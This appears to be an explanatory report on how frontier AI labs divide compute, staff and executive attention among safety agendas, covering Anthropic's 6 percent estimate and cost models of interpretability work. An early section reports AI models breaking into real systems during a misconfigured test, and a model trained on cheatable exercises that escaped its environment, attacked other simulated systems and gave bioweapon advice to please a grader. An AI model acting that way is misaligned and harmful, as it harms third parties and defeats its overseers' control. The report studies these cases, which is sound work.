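# How frontier AI labs fund their own safety research: compute, staff and reorganizations

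## What funds safety research inside an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also employ people to make the models safer, and they fund most of that work themselves, drawing on the same chips and payroll they use to build and sell the models. No outside funder reviews the proposals. A handful of executives decide how much each safety team gets, mostly in private, and can later change the amount.

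The labs are big enough that even a small share of their compute or staff is a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Its estimate for Anthropic was lower, though probably still over 1 million at the end of 2025. In *OpenAI*, an organization chart for the news site The Information, Palazzolo put the company's staff at roughly 4,500 in July 2026.

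### What safety teams do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a series of accidents at the company in the summer of 2026 that involved most kinds of safety work.

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could do serious damage. As part of this testing, an outside organization was checking how well Claude, Anthropic's model, could break into computer systems. Claude's usual protections were turned off because they would have hidden what it could do. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and in three incidents Claude got into real systems that belonged to other people.

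Anthropic turned partly to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find out whether Claude had understood that the systems were real. Inspecting the model's internal state directly may reveal something that its written answers do not.

Explaining why a model would behave like this is a task for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic suspected that the cause was its own training exercises, some of which a model could pass by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 exercises of that kind and put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing as bad, and neither did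 several models that Anthropic sells.

Product safeguards protect the version of a model that customers use. Claude ships with automated classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited requests, such as those for malware.

A line of work like one of these, with its own methods, people and goals, is called a safety agenda. Safety agendas compete for resources with each other and with capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. The economist Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell safety research from capability research. Fixing the faulty training exercises is an example, since a model that stops cheating at programming tasks is also a better programmer.

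### Compute, headcount and leadership attention

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which labs measure in chip-hours or money. Gan divides its uses into serving customers, capability research and safety research. R&D compute covers all research and model development, but not serving customers. While a chip runs a safety experiment, it isn't serving customers or training the next model. In its share prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. At an event covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said there "just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand.

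*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the best public description of how a lab allocates chips. OpenAI's leaders reassessed the compute budget every quarter, and a team that ran short in between could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond its budget. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment safety team that its flex requests had been turned down, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Kahn's sources were anonymous and neither executive responded to him, so this is one side's account. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the chips belong to a parent company that has other uses for them, and Epoch AI is not sure that the labs get even half of them.

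Labs rarely publish how much of their resources goes to safety research. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said of OpenAI's newest model that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gave no figure.

Headcount is the number of staff positions a team may fill. Executives usually set the number, and the team's lead chooses the people. Executives can also reassign existing staff, which is much faster than hiring. In April 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI similarly put 25 percent of its production engineers on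 securing its own systems. Both companies favored security, which overlaps with safety research but isn't the same thing. Executives can use the same power to move people off a safety team.

Leadership attention is the hardest of these resources to measure. It consists of a reporting line to someone who makes decisions, a say over whether a model ships, and a place in the company's plan. A team can have chips and people and still have nobody act on its results. The chief executive and a few deputies control leadership attention, and it often determines how many chips and people a team gets. According to Kahn's sources, when the cofounder Ilya Sutskever stopped working at the company, Superalignment lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its chips.

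A safety team also loses an executive's attention when that executive leaves. Palazzolo's chart, last updated on July 16, 2026, showed Brockman reporting to chief executive Sam Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By August 25, *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) was citing a report in The Verge that Brockman ran the company day to day, after a series of executives had left. A safety team that had spent the spring winning over one of those executives would have had to start again.

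Boards and owners have authority over all these people. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes an unusual split of power between a trust and the founders. The trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders casts 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The law also requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public-benefit purpose. These arrangements might well affect who runs the company and what they care about, but they don't entitle any team to a set number of chips.

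### How an allocation differs from a grant

A university researcher who wins a grant from a foundation or government agency gets a stated amount for a stated term, under a contract. Funders sometimes withdraw early, but the researcher can then use the contract to contest the decision, and there is usually a procedure for doing so.

Labs get contractual commitments when they rent chips from another company. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use its Colossus data centers, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). A safety team that runs its experiments on those chips has no such agreement with Anthropic, or at least none that anyone has published. It has an internal allocation, which an executive can change in a week without notice. The team can object and its members can quit,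 but it has no right of appeal. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within days of the team leaders' resignations in May 2024, and told the roughly 25 people who remained that they would move to other teams.

Researchers still have good reasons to accept these terms. An allocation can grow as quickly as it can shrink, without an application or a wait for a review panel. The work may also be impossible anywhere else. Anthropic's cheating experiment used the company's own training exercises. Anthropic had either caught a model cheating on them during a real training run or found on review that they were open to cheating. A well-funded outside researcher could have built imitations, but would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the originals.

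### One team's year

This example follows a safety team of twelve at a fictional AI lab. The numbers below are invented, but most of the events resemble ones at real companies. The team studies whether a model's written reasoning matches what the model does, and its main plan for the year is to run an experiment that requires training a large model several times.

In January the safety team asks for 3,000 chips for the quarter and gets 1,200. The vice president of research has more requests than chips and gives priority to a training run for the next model. Nobody tells the team that its work matters less than before, but the team lead runs the experiment on a smaller model and accepts that the result may not hold for larger ones.

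In March the lab approves four new positions. By April the team has filled one. That month a security scare leads executives to lend three of the team's engineers to another group for about ten weeks. By the time they return in June, the lab has withdrawn the unfilled positions.

The new model also launches in June. Customers like it, and every spare chip goes to serving them, so the vice president turns down the imaginary team's request for flex compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a similar conflict at OpenAI, where Brockman complained in a company video that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research. The launch also helps the team, though. The lab needs evidence that the model is safe to release, and a small monitoring tool that two team members built on the side catches real problems. Executives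 who have never read the team's papers now know its name.

In September the vice president of research leaves. The successor moves the team under the head of product safety, who wants the monitoring tool in every product and assigns six more engineers to the tool. The big experiment is missing from the next quarter's plan, though nobody quite decided to cancel it. The two researchers who cared most about the experiment start taking calls from other employers.

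By December the safety agenda the team began the year with is over, and the lab never announced it. This is quiet deprioritization, a cut in resources or standing that a company does not make public. The team has seventeen people, more than it had in January, so anyone outside the lab who counted staff would conclude that safety research had grown. Its work also reaches millions of users. The lab may not have made a mistake, because the monitoring tool may well prevent more harm than the experiment would have.

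### What the claim is, and what would count against it

The imaginary year illustrates the claim that decisions about compute, headcount and leadership attention determine which safety agendas survive at real labs. That claim could be wrong in several ways.

Leaders may cut an agenda's resources because it has already stopped producing results, as they should. If this is the usual pattern, the allocation of resources mostly reflects which ideas worked. Whether cuts cause agendas to end or follow from their failure is easier to judge when a team's resources changed for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a product launch, a merger of departments or an executive's departure. The claim that cuts end agendas would be weaker if agendas tended to survive such changes, or if they often ended while they still had plenty of chips, people and support.

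The real decisions may instead be made outside the company, with executives just passing them on. The summer of 2026 offers a partial test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks after its incidents. Between the incidents and the announcements of the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses.

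There is little evidence for that reading, though it is possible. Anthropic attributes its pause to the incidents. The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is hard to describe the letter as pressure from outside the leadership. And Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month in April, well before these events. Outside events can evidently force companies to act, but the companies still chose what to pause and when to resume. This bothered Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards. He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

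Those pauses concerned training, and a pause in training does not by itself give a safety team any resources. But the same few people control both training and safety budgets, so much the same question applies to the budgets, which is whether anything constrains those people. The main candidates are laws, public promises of compute, and safety frameworks, which are policies stating what tests and safeguards a lab will apply as its models become more dangerous. If any of these reliably kept a research agenda going after executives had lost interest in it, that would be the strongest evidence against the claim.

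## How labs divide their compute and what share goes to safety

To tell whether a lab's leaders have protected or cut safety research, outsiders need to know how much it was getting before. Among the frontier labs, only Anthropic appears to have published a figure for safety's share of its compute. It estimated that safety accounted for about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Whether that is a large share depends on how the rest of the compute was used and what is counted in the total.

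### What else the chips could be doing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, calls for labs to publish how they divide their compute. In its made-up example of such a disclosure, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 21 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for research that does little or nothing for capability, and 4 percent for classifiers that check customers' traffic for misuse. The remaining 7 percent sits idle.

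Serving customers means running finished models to answer requests. It brings in money at once, and a lab with too few chips for it has to turn people away or slow them down. An Anthropic employee told subscribers that they would use up their five-hour limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, so that the company could manage growing demand (the announcement appears in the newsletter *AI 162 visions of mythos*). Some serving also counts as research. Of the 21 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, 2 points go to conversations the lab later uses to train its models.

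Capability research includes the training of new models, the experiments that come before it, and the AI agents that now do much of the work. Its demand for chips grows as those agents improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is R&D compute. If AI tools double L, an extra chip produces 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much progress as before, so the lab gains by moving chips into research until C has doubled too.

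The same argument should favor more chips for safety teams, since AI tools speed them up too. But it holds only if the lab wants safety results about as much as it wants a better model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the company's share prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI automate AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

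Most safety experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run, but somebody has to decide to give them chips.

Safeguards run on live traffic, so when a lab's traffic doubles, the compute its classifiers need roughly doubles too, without any executive deciding to allocate more to safety. OpenAI also runs monitors that add to its compute use. Compute for safety research doesn't grow automatically with traffic, so a lab's total "safety" compute can rise steadily while its research compute stays flat.

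Some idle capacity is unavoidable. Dean and Larsen count spare machines kept to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks that the lab hasn't started using. A fall in demand could add much more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives one figure for Anthropic's planned spending, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would have spare chips for safety experiments, but it would also be short of money and might prefer to rent the chips out.

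### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to its prospectus, so the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night, and by default none are reserved for safety research.

A shared pool also makes the accounting harder. A chip's monthly bill doesn't show what the chip was used for, so Anthropic has to estimate the split between R&D and serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. The total agrees with earlier press reports of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, collected in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

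The chips also differ. Anthropic, for example, rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. To add them up, a company has to convert them into a common unit, and the total depends on the conversion rates. A team that gets older chips will have a larger share of the chip-hours than of the computing power.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic gets more than 40 percent of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but does not disclose how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. These cloud companies can run Claude for their own customers on chips that Anthropic doesn't control, so safety's share of compute depends on whether those chips are counted. Epoch AI thinks that including them would raise Anthropic's total by roughly a quarter.

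### Anthropic's measurement

The 6 percent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, and the post was meant to show what labs could measure if they agreed to one. It covers how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

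Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic counted a project as safety research only if it did not also advance capability, and it left out the compute used by its safety classifiers. The company called the estimate conservative, and it can reasonably be treated as a minimum for all the compute Anthropic uses to make its models safer.

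Press accounts agree on the 6 percent figure but disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. This is plausible, since the biggest training runs are mostly capability work and leaving them out would raise safety's share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12 percent as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, which would not be a measure of safety work. This is also plausible, because Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and a lab would need to know their share before it could cap it.

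The 26 percent in IT之家's title is a share of tasks, so it should not be confused with either version of the 12 percent. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then researched how the company performs each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. By that measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share of tasks is a poor guide to the share of compute, because one task can take an AI agent a few minutes of chip time while another occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

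Anthropic described its metrics as prototypes and said that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor metrics like these with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. It also warned that compute is a poor measure of overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training does.

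Another weakness is that the measurement covers a single week. If a lab paused a third of its capability work and left its safety teams alone, safety's share would rise from 6 percent to almost 9 percent without any more chips going to safety. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in 2026, after that summer's accidents. A big training run would lower the share. To tell a change in priorities from these fluctuations, an outsider would need the figure for many weeks, preferably with chip-hours as well as the percentage.

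### How the denominator changes the answer

Safety research's share of all compute is smaller than its 6 percent share of R&D compute. Gan interprets one lab's 2026 accounts to mean that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is consistent with Downing's account of Anthropic's bill. If R&D made up all of that 73 percent, safety research would have had about 4.4 percent of all compute (0.06 × 0.73).

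The true share could be somewhat higher than 4.4 percent, because 73 percent is a minimum, but it can't exceed 6 percent. It could also be lower, because chips that aren't serving paying customers may be idle, running classifiers or answering people who use the free version. Adding the cloud companies' chips, using Epoch AI's estimate of a quarter, lowers the share to about 3.5 percent.

The two figures also cover different periods and use different units. Anthropic based the 6 percent on compute use during one week in July, while the prospectus accounts are in dollars and cover January through June, when the company's quarterly spending was doubling. The accounts don't separate safety from capability by the July rule or show how many chips were idle. The 4.4 percent is good enough to show the scale, but not to compare with another lab's figure to the nearest point. It comes to about $390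 million over the half year, assuming the week in July was typical.

The table uses Dean and Larsen's example to show how much depends on these choices. It counts their 4 percent for research that does little for capability as safety research, though in a real lab some of that research would not be about safety. The last row assumes that a tenth of the capability research also makes models safer.

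| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Safety research | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 11.1% |
| Safety research, classifiers and a tenth of capability research | R&D compute and classifiers | 20% |

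The lab could truthfully publish any of these numbers for the same use of its chips. In this example, changing the denominator raises the safety share by about half, from 4 to 5.9 percent, and widening the definition of safety then more than triples it. So when a lab announces a share, the first thing to ask for is its definition of safety.

### What the other labs have disclosed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published any comparable measurement. OpenAI once promised 20 percent of its compute to a safety team, but that doesn't show how much the team used. The public evidence for these labs is mostly about their total compute, and even that is uncertain.

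OpenAI has disclosed the most. It published the power capacity of the data centers it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, based on the power needs of Nvidia's main models and assumptions about which ones OpenAI used. The result was broadly consistent with press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. One percent of Epoch AI's estimate is about 17,000 H100s. Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so one percent of that year's budget would be $500 million, and the difference between 4 and 6 percent could pay for a large research program.

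Google has a larger pool of compute, but it's hard to say how much of it goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI estimated that the company owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini, Google's own model, for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including running Gemini for cloud customers, gets slightly less than half of the total. The share going to safety would therefore look about twice as large if measured against DeepMind's compute instead of all of Google's.

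Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that it split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and the recommender systems behind its feeds and ads. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later promised the company's AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while recruiting researchers. He was competing for people who wanted to build powerful models, and his promise did not reserve any compute for safety.

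At xAI, now part of SpaceX, the lab's own work also competes for chips with a rival that rents them. Epoch AI estimated xAI's compute at 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison, SpaceX describes using its data centers for its own products, such as the Grok 5 model then in training, and for outside customers. The main outside customer is Anthropic, which in 2026 rented all of the first Colossus data center, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the second. The first data center alone equaled close to half of xAI's compute a few months earlier, though the company was also expanding the second site. The deal shows that a lab can quickly find chips for another use if somebody pays enough.

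Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, covers the same five labs. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it estimates the compute each lab uses for R&D and inference (running finished models), not the compute each lab owns. That gives a better denominator for calculating safety's share, particularly for labs that rent most of their chips. But the estimate covers all research, training and inference, and because it is built from data centers and cloud contracts, it can't be used to work out how much compute safety teams use. Outsiders depend on the labs for that figure.

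### Where the line around safety goes

It is hard to measure how much compute goes to safety because a lot of research serves both safety and other goals, as Anthropic's repairs to its training exercises do. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Evaluations can reveal a dangerous skill, and they can also show researchers which skill to improve next.

Dean and Larsen count all such work as capability compute, because their definition includes any compute that has a positive effect on capability, whatever else it does. They want to be able to verify a slowdown, and a lab could evade limits on capability research if experiments that also improve capability qualified as safety. They concede that many cases are hard to classify, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute to make large gains in capability. Anthropic's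 July rule is similar, so it produces a low figure for safety's share.

Most of a lab's incentives favor a broad definition of safety research. Reporting a larger safety share helps with regulators, the public, and researchers choosing where to work. If a lab has promised a share of its compute to safety, the easiest way to keep the promise is to relabel work it was going to do anyway. Limits on capability research would create a similar temptation. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capability work among the evasions that worry them most, and add that it can happen without deliberate deception. A team lead classifying a project will often know which label the company would prefer, and can usually find an honest argument for it.

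Labs sometimes have reason to understate how much they devote to safety. Investors may dislike hearing that a company gives up revenue for it, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to give up. In September, Anthropic was asking other labs to slow down with it. A narrow definition of safety research was useful then, because a broad one would have raised suspicions that it was hiding capability work. The narrow definition makes its 6 percent figure more believable, since labs are usually tempted to count generously, although Anthropic itself decided which work counted.

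Under the narrow rule, a lab gets no credit for mixed work, though some of that work may prevent more harm than a pure safety experiment would. A lab that cared only about its published share would have a reason to avoid research that made models both safer and better. Under the wide rule, almost anything that makes a model more reliable could count as safety work. Reporting mixed work as a separate category would avoid both problems, but someone would still have to decide what belongs in it.

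Even a perfectly measured share would leave out how much compute the safety teams requested. Anthropic's 6 percent is an estimate of what safety research used. If the teams requested about that much, 6 percent may be plenty, since their experiments are small. If they requested three times as much, as the invented team in the earlier example nearly did, the lab would have denied compute for most of the work they wanted to do.

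## Research limited by compute and research limited by staff

How much a cut in chips hurts a team depends on the kind of research it does. A team that trains models could lose most of a year's work if it lost half its chips, while a team that works on mathematical proofs might lose very little. Research is compute-bound if the main limit on its output is access to chips, and headcount-bound if the main limit is the number of skilled people. To classify a safety agenda, it helps to ask whether the team would get more done with twice the chips or twice the people.

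### The cost of looking inside a model

Labs seldom publish what their safety experiments cost. The main exception is interpretability, especially work on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so a researcher learns little from reading the numbers individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can recognize.

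To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, where x is the original list of numbers, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of features in use. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. The compute required grows in proportion to the length of the list, the number of features in the dictionary and the amount of text. Researchers also need a separate autoencoder for each place in the model they want to examine.

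*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of small models that Google had released publicly. The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. The team trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (some 22 million gigabytes) to disk. The project used more than 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

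A fifth of GPT-3's training compute is a lot for a university but very little for a frontier lab. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and one H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 35,000 hours to do a fifth of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost a little over $100,000, and a thousand H100s would finish in a day and a half. Google probably spent more on the ten authors' salaries.

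Even so, the team had to ration compute. Its widest autoencoders had about a million features and trained on 16 billion tokens, while the narrowest had about 16,000 features and trained on 4 billion. By the proportions above, training one of the widest took about 256 times as much compute as training one of the narrowest, and the team trained the widest at only three layers of each of the two smaller models. In the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, it covered three of 46 layers. Frontier models are much bigger, so fully covering one would take many times the compute used for Gemma Scope.

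The technique takes little compute on a small scale. For *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a more theoretical study, researchers trained an autoencoder on a language model in about 24 hours with a single Nvidia A100, a chip older than the H100. Their experiments on toy models took half an hour each on a gaming card. Work like this is limited by staff, since a thousand more chips would help little.

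Good engineering can also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active at a time, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes software that skips the inactive ones, which in theory cuts compute by up to a factor of six. Gemma Scope's team wrote a system that let several training jobs share one stream of data from disk, because a single job could need more than a gibibyte per second. The team also stored its activations instead of recomputing them for each job, and calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

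Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, although its interpretability team had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the release covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

After a sparse autoencoder has been trained, people still have to interpret the features it finds. A person who spent one minute on each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features would need about 250 working years. Researchers often have language models draft the labels instead, which uses more compute. Lieberum and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder is, and developing one is work for researchers.

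### Experiments that require training models

Another compute-heavy agenda is training models with deliberate flaws, such as a habit of cheating or a hidden goal, to learn how the flaws arise and whether safety methods can find or remove them. Anthropic's cheating experiment is an example. One trained model is rarely enough, because researchers also need a comparison model without the flaw, versions in which the flaw is weaker or stronger, and repeats to rule out chance. Studying three flaws at four strengths, with three runs of each, would take 36 training runs before anyone had tried a remedy.

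Each of those runs can take little compute on a small open model. But labs want to know about their largest models, and a flaw that takes hold in a small model may behave differently in a large one. More chips would let labs run the same number of experiments on larger models, which would make the evidence more relevant.

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In one common experiment, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers and measure how much of its full ability the strong model shows. In another, two models debate a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The training and the long debates take compute. If the judges are people, the team also has to recruit and pay them, so scalable oversight research can be limited by compute in one project and by staff in another.

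### Work that depends on people

Theoretical research has traditionally needed little compute. For example, a theorist trying to prove that a training method can't reward a certain kind of deception would mostly need time, colleagues and a whiteboard.

Designing a safety test means deciding what it should measure and how a model might pass it for the wrong reasons. Running the test takes compute, sometimes a lot, but repeating a badly designed test only makes the wrong answer more precise. More compute would not have prevented the misconfigured test behind Claude's break-ins in the summer of 2026, though another engineer checking the network settings might have.

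A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people who write one have to know the model, the product and the likely attacks. They use little compute themselves, but much of their evidence comes from tests that other teams run, so a project limited by staff can stall because another team lacks compute.

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task, is slow. An agent that works for a day can leave a transcript of 100,000 words, which takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Automated searches are faster, but a careful reader may notice something that nobody thought to search for.

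Gan's model of how a lab should fund safety allows for this kind of work. In the model, when much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra safety compute achieves relatively little, and slowing capability research becomes the better option because it gives the other kinds of progress more time.

### A simple production function

Economists often describe output that depends on two inputs with a formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function. For a safety team it could be

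Q = C^a × L^(1−a)

where Q is research output, C is compute, L is staff and a is a number between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the more the team depends on compute. The table is an illustration and not a measurement. It gives a team's output after each change as a percentage of what it would otherwise have been.

| Change | Compute-bound (a = 0.8) | Balanced (a = 0.5) | Headcount-bound (a = 0.2) |
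| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the compute | 57% | 71% | 87% |
| Half the staff | 87% | 71% | 57% |
| Half of both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the compute | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Twice the compute | 174% | 141% | 115% |

The fourth row matches the hypothetical team that asked for 3,000 chips and got 1,200. That team studied models by training them, so it probably belongs in the first column and lost about half its output. A theory team with the same cut would have lost a sixth.

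By the same formula, a compute-bound team that lost half its chips would need 16 times as many people (2^(0.8/0.2)) to maintain its output, while a headcount-bound team would need only 19 percent more. An executive who takes chips from a compute-bound team and gives it a few extra positions has therefore made up for very little of the loss.

Published estimates of the compute exponent, a, cover AI research as a whole, which is mostly capability research, and not any particular safety agenda. Gan assumes 0.5, and Tadepalli uses 0.45 in a model of AI software progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit about one of Anthropic's models, contains a guess that staff working five times as fast would double overall progress. That implies a staff exponent of about 0.43, since 5^0.43 is roughly 2, and so an a of 0.57.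 Anthropic thinks doubling progress would take a much larger speed-up, about 40 times by the post's estimate, which puts a near 0.8. Faster staff aren't quite the same as more staff, because a bigger team spends more time coordinating.

The formula fails when an experiment needs a minimum amount of compute. If a training run takes 3,000 chips for a full quarter, a team with 1,200 gets an unfinished run, or a smaller experiment that answers a somewhat different question, rather than 48 percent of the result. A model that doesn't fit in the memory of the available chips may not run at all. The invented team chose the smaller experiment, and the formula can't measure how much less that was worth.

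The formula also treats people as interchangeable, so losing any one of four researchers has the same effect. In a small theory group, only one person may understand the main proof. The formula assumes that a is constant as well, though a can change quickly. If a project came to need only a sixth of the compute, it could go from being limited by compute to being limited by staff within weeks.

### Fast shocks and slow ones

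Compute budgets can change monthly or faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives an example. On August 7 the company restricted work on its new Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, in the training work the paper analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of those chips beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

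When chips come free at a lab, other researchers take them within days. A safety team with an experiment ready to run might benefit, but a team that loses its chips for a month is unlikely to find them idle when it asks for them back.

Staff budgets generally change about once a year, and hiring takes months after that. Executives can move existing staff sooner, but they can't hire or train an experienced researcher at short notice.

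Compute-bound agendas therefore face frequent cuts that may be brief, while cuts to headcount-bound agendas are rarer but last longer. Under the formula, a compute-bound team that gets 40 percent of its chips for one quarter and its full budget for the rest of the year loses 13 percent of the year's output. A headcount-bound team that loses half its people and takes a year to replace them loses 43 percent. The compute-bound team can also prepare for cuts by saving partly trained models and stored activations, then resuming when chips come free. Gemma Scope also helps when compute is short, since outside researchers can study its finished autoencoders without training them again.

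A team can't store a researcher's judgment in the same way, though good notes help. A team limited by staff has the advantage in a chip shortage because it can carry on almost as usual. That may also make it less visible to the executives who allocate chips.

### Agents that turn staff work into compute

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own for minutes or hours, make the distinction between compute and staff less clear. When a researcher gives an agent a job that a colleague would once have done, the lab pays for compute instead of staff time.

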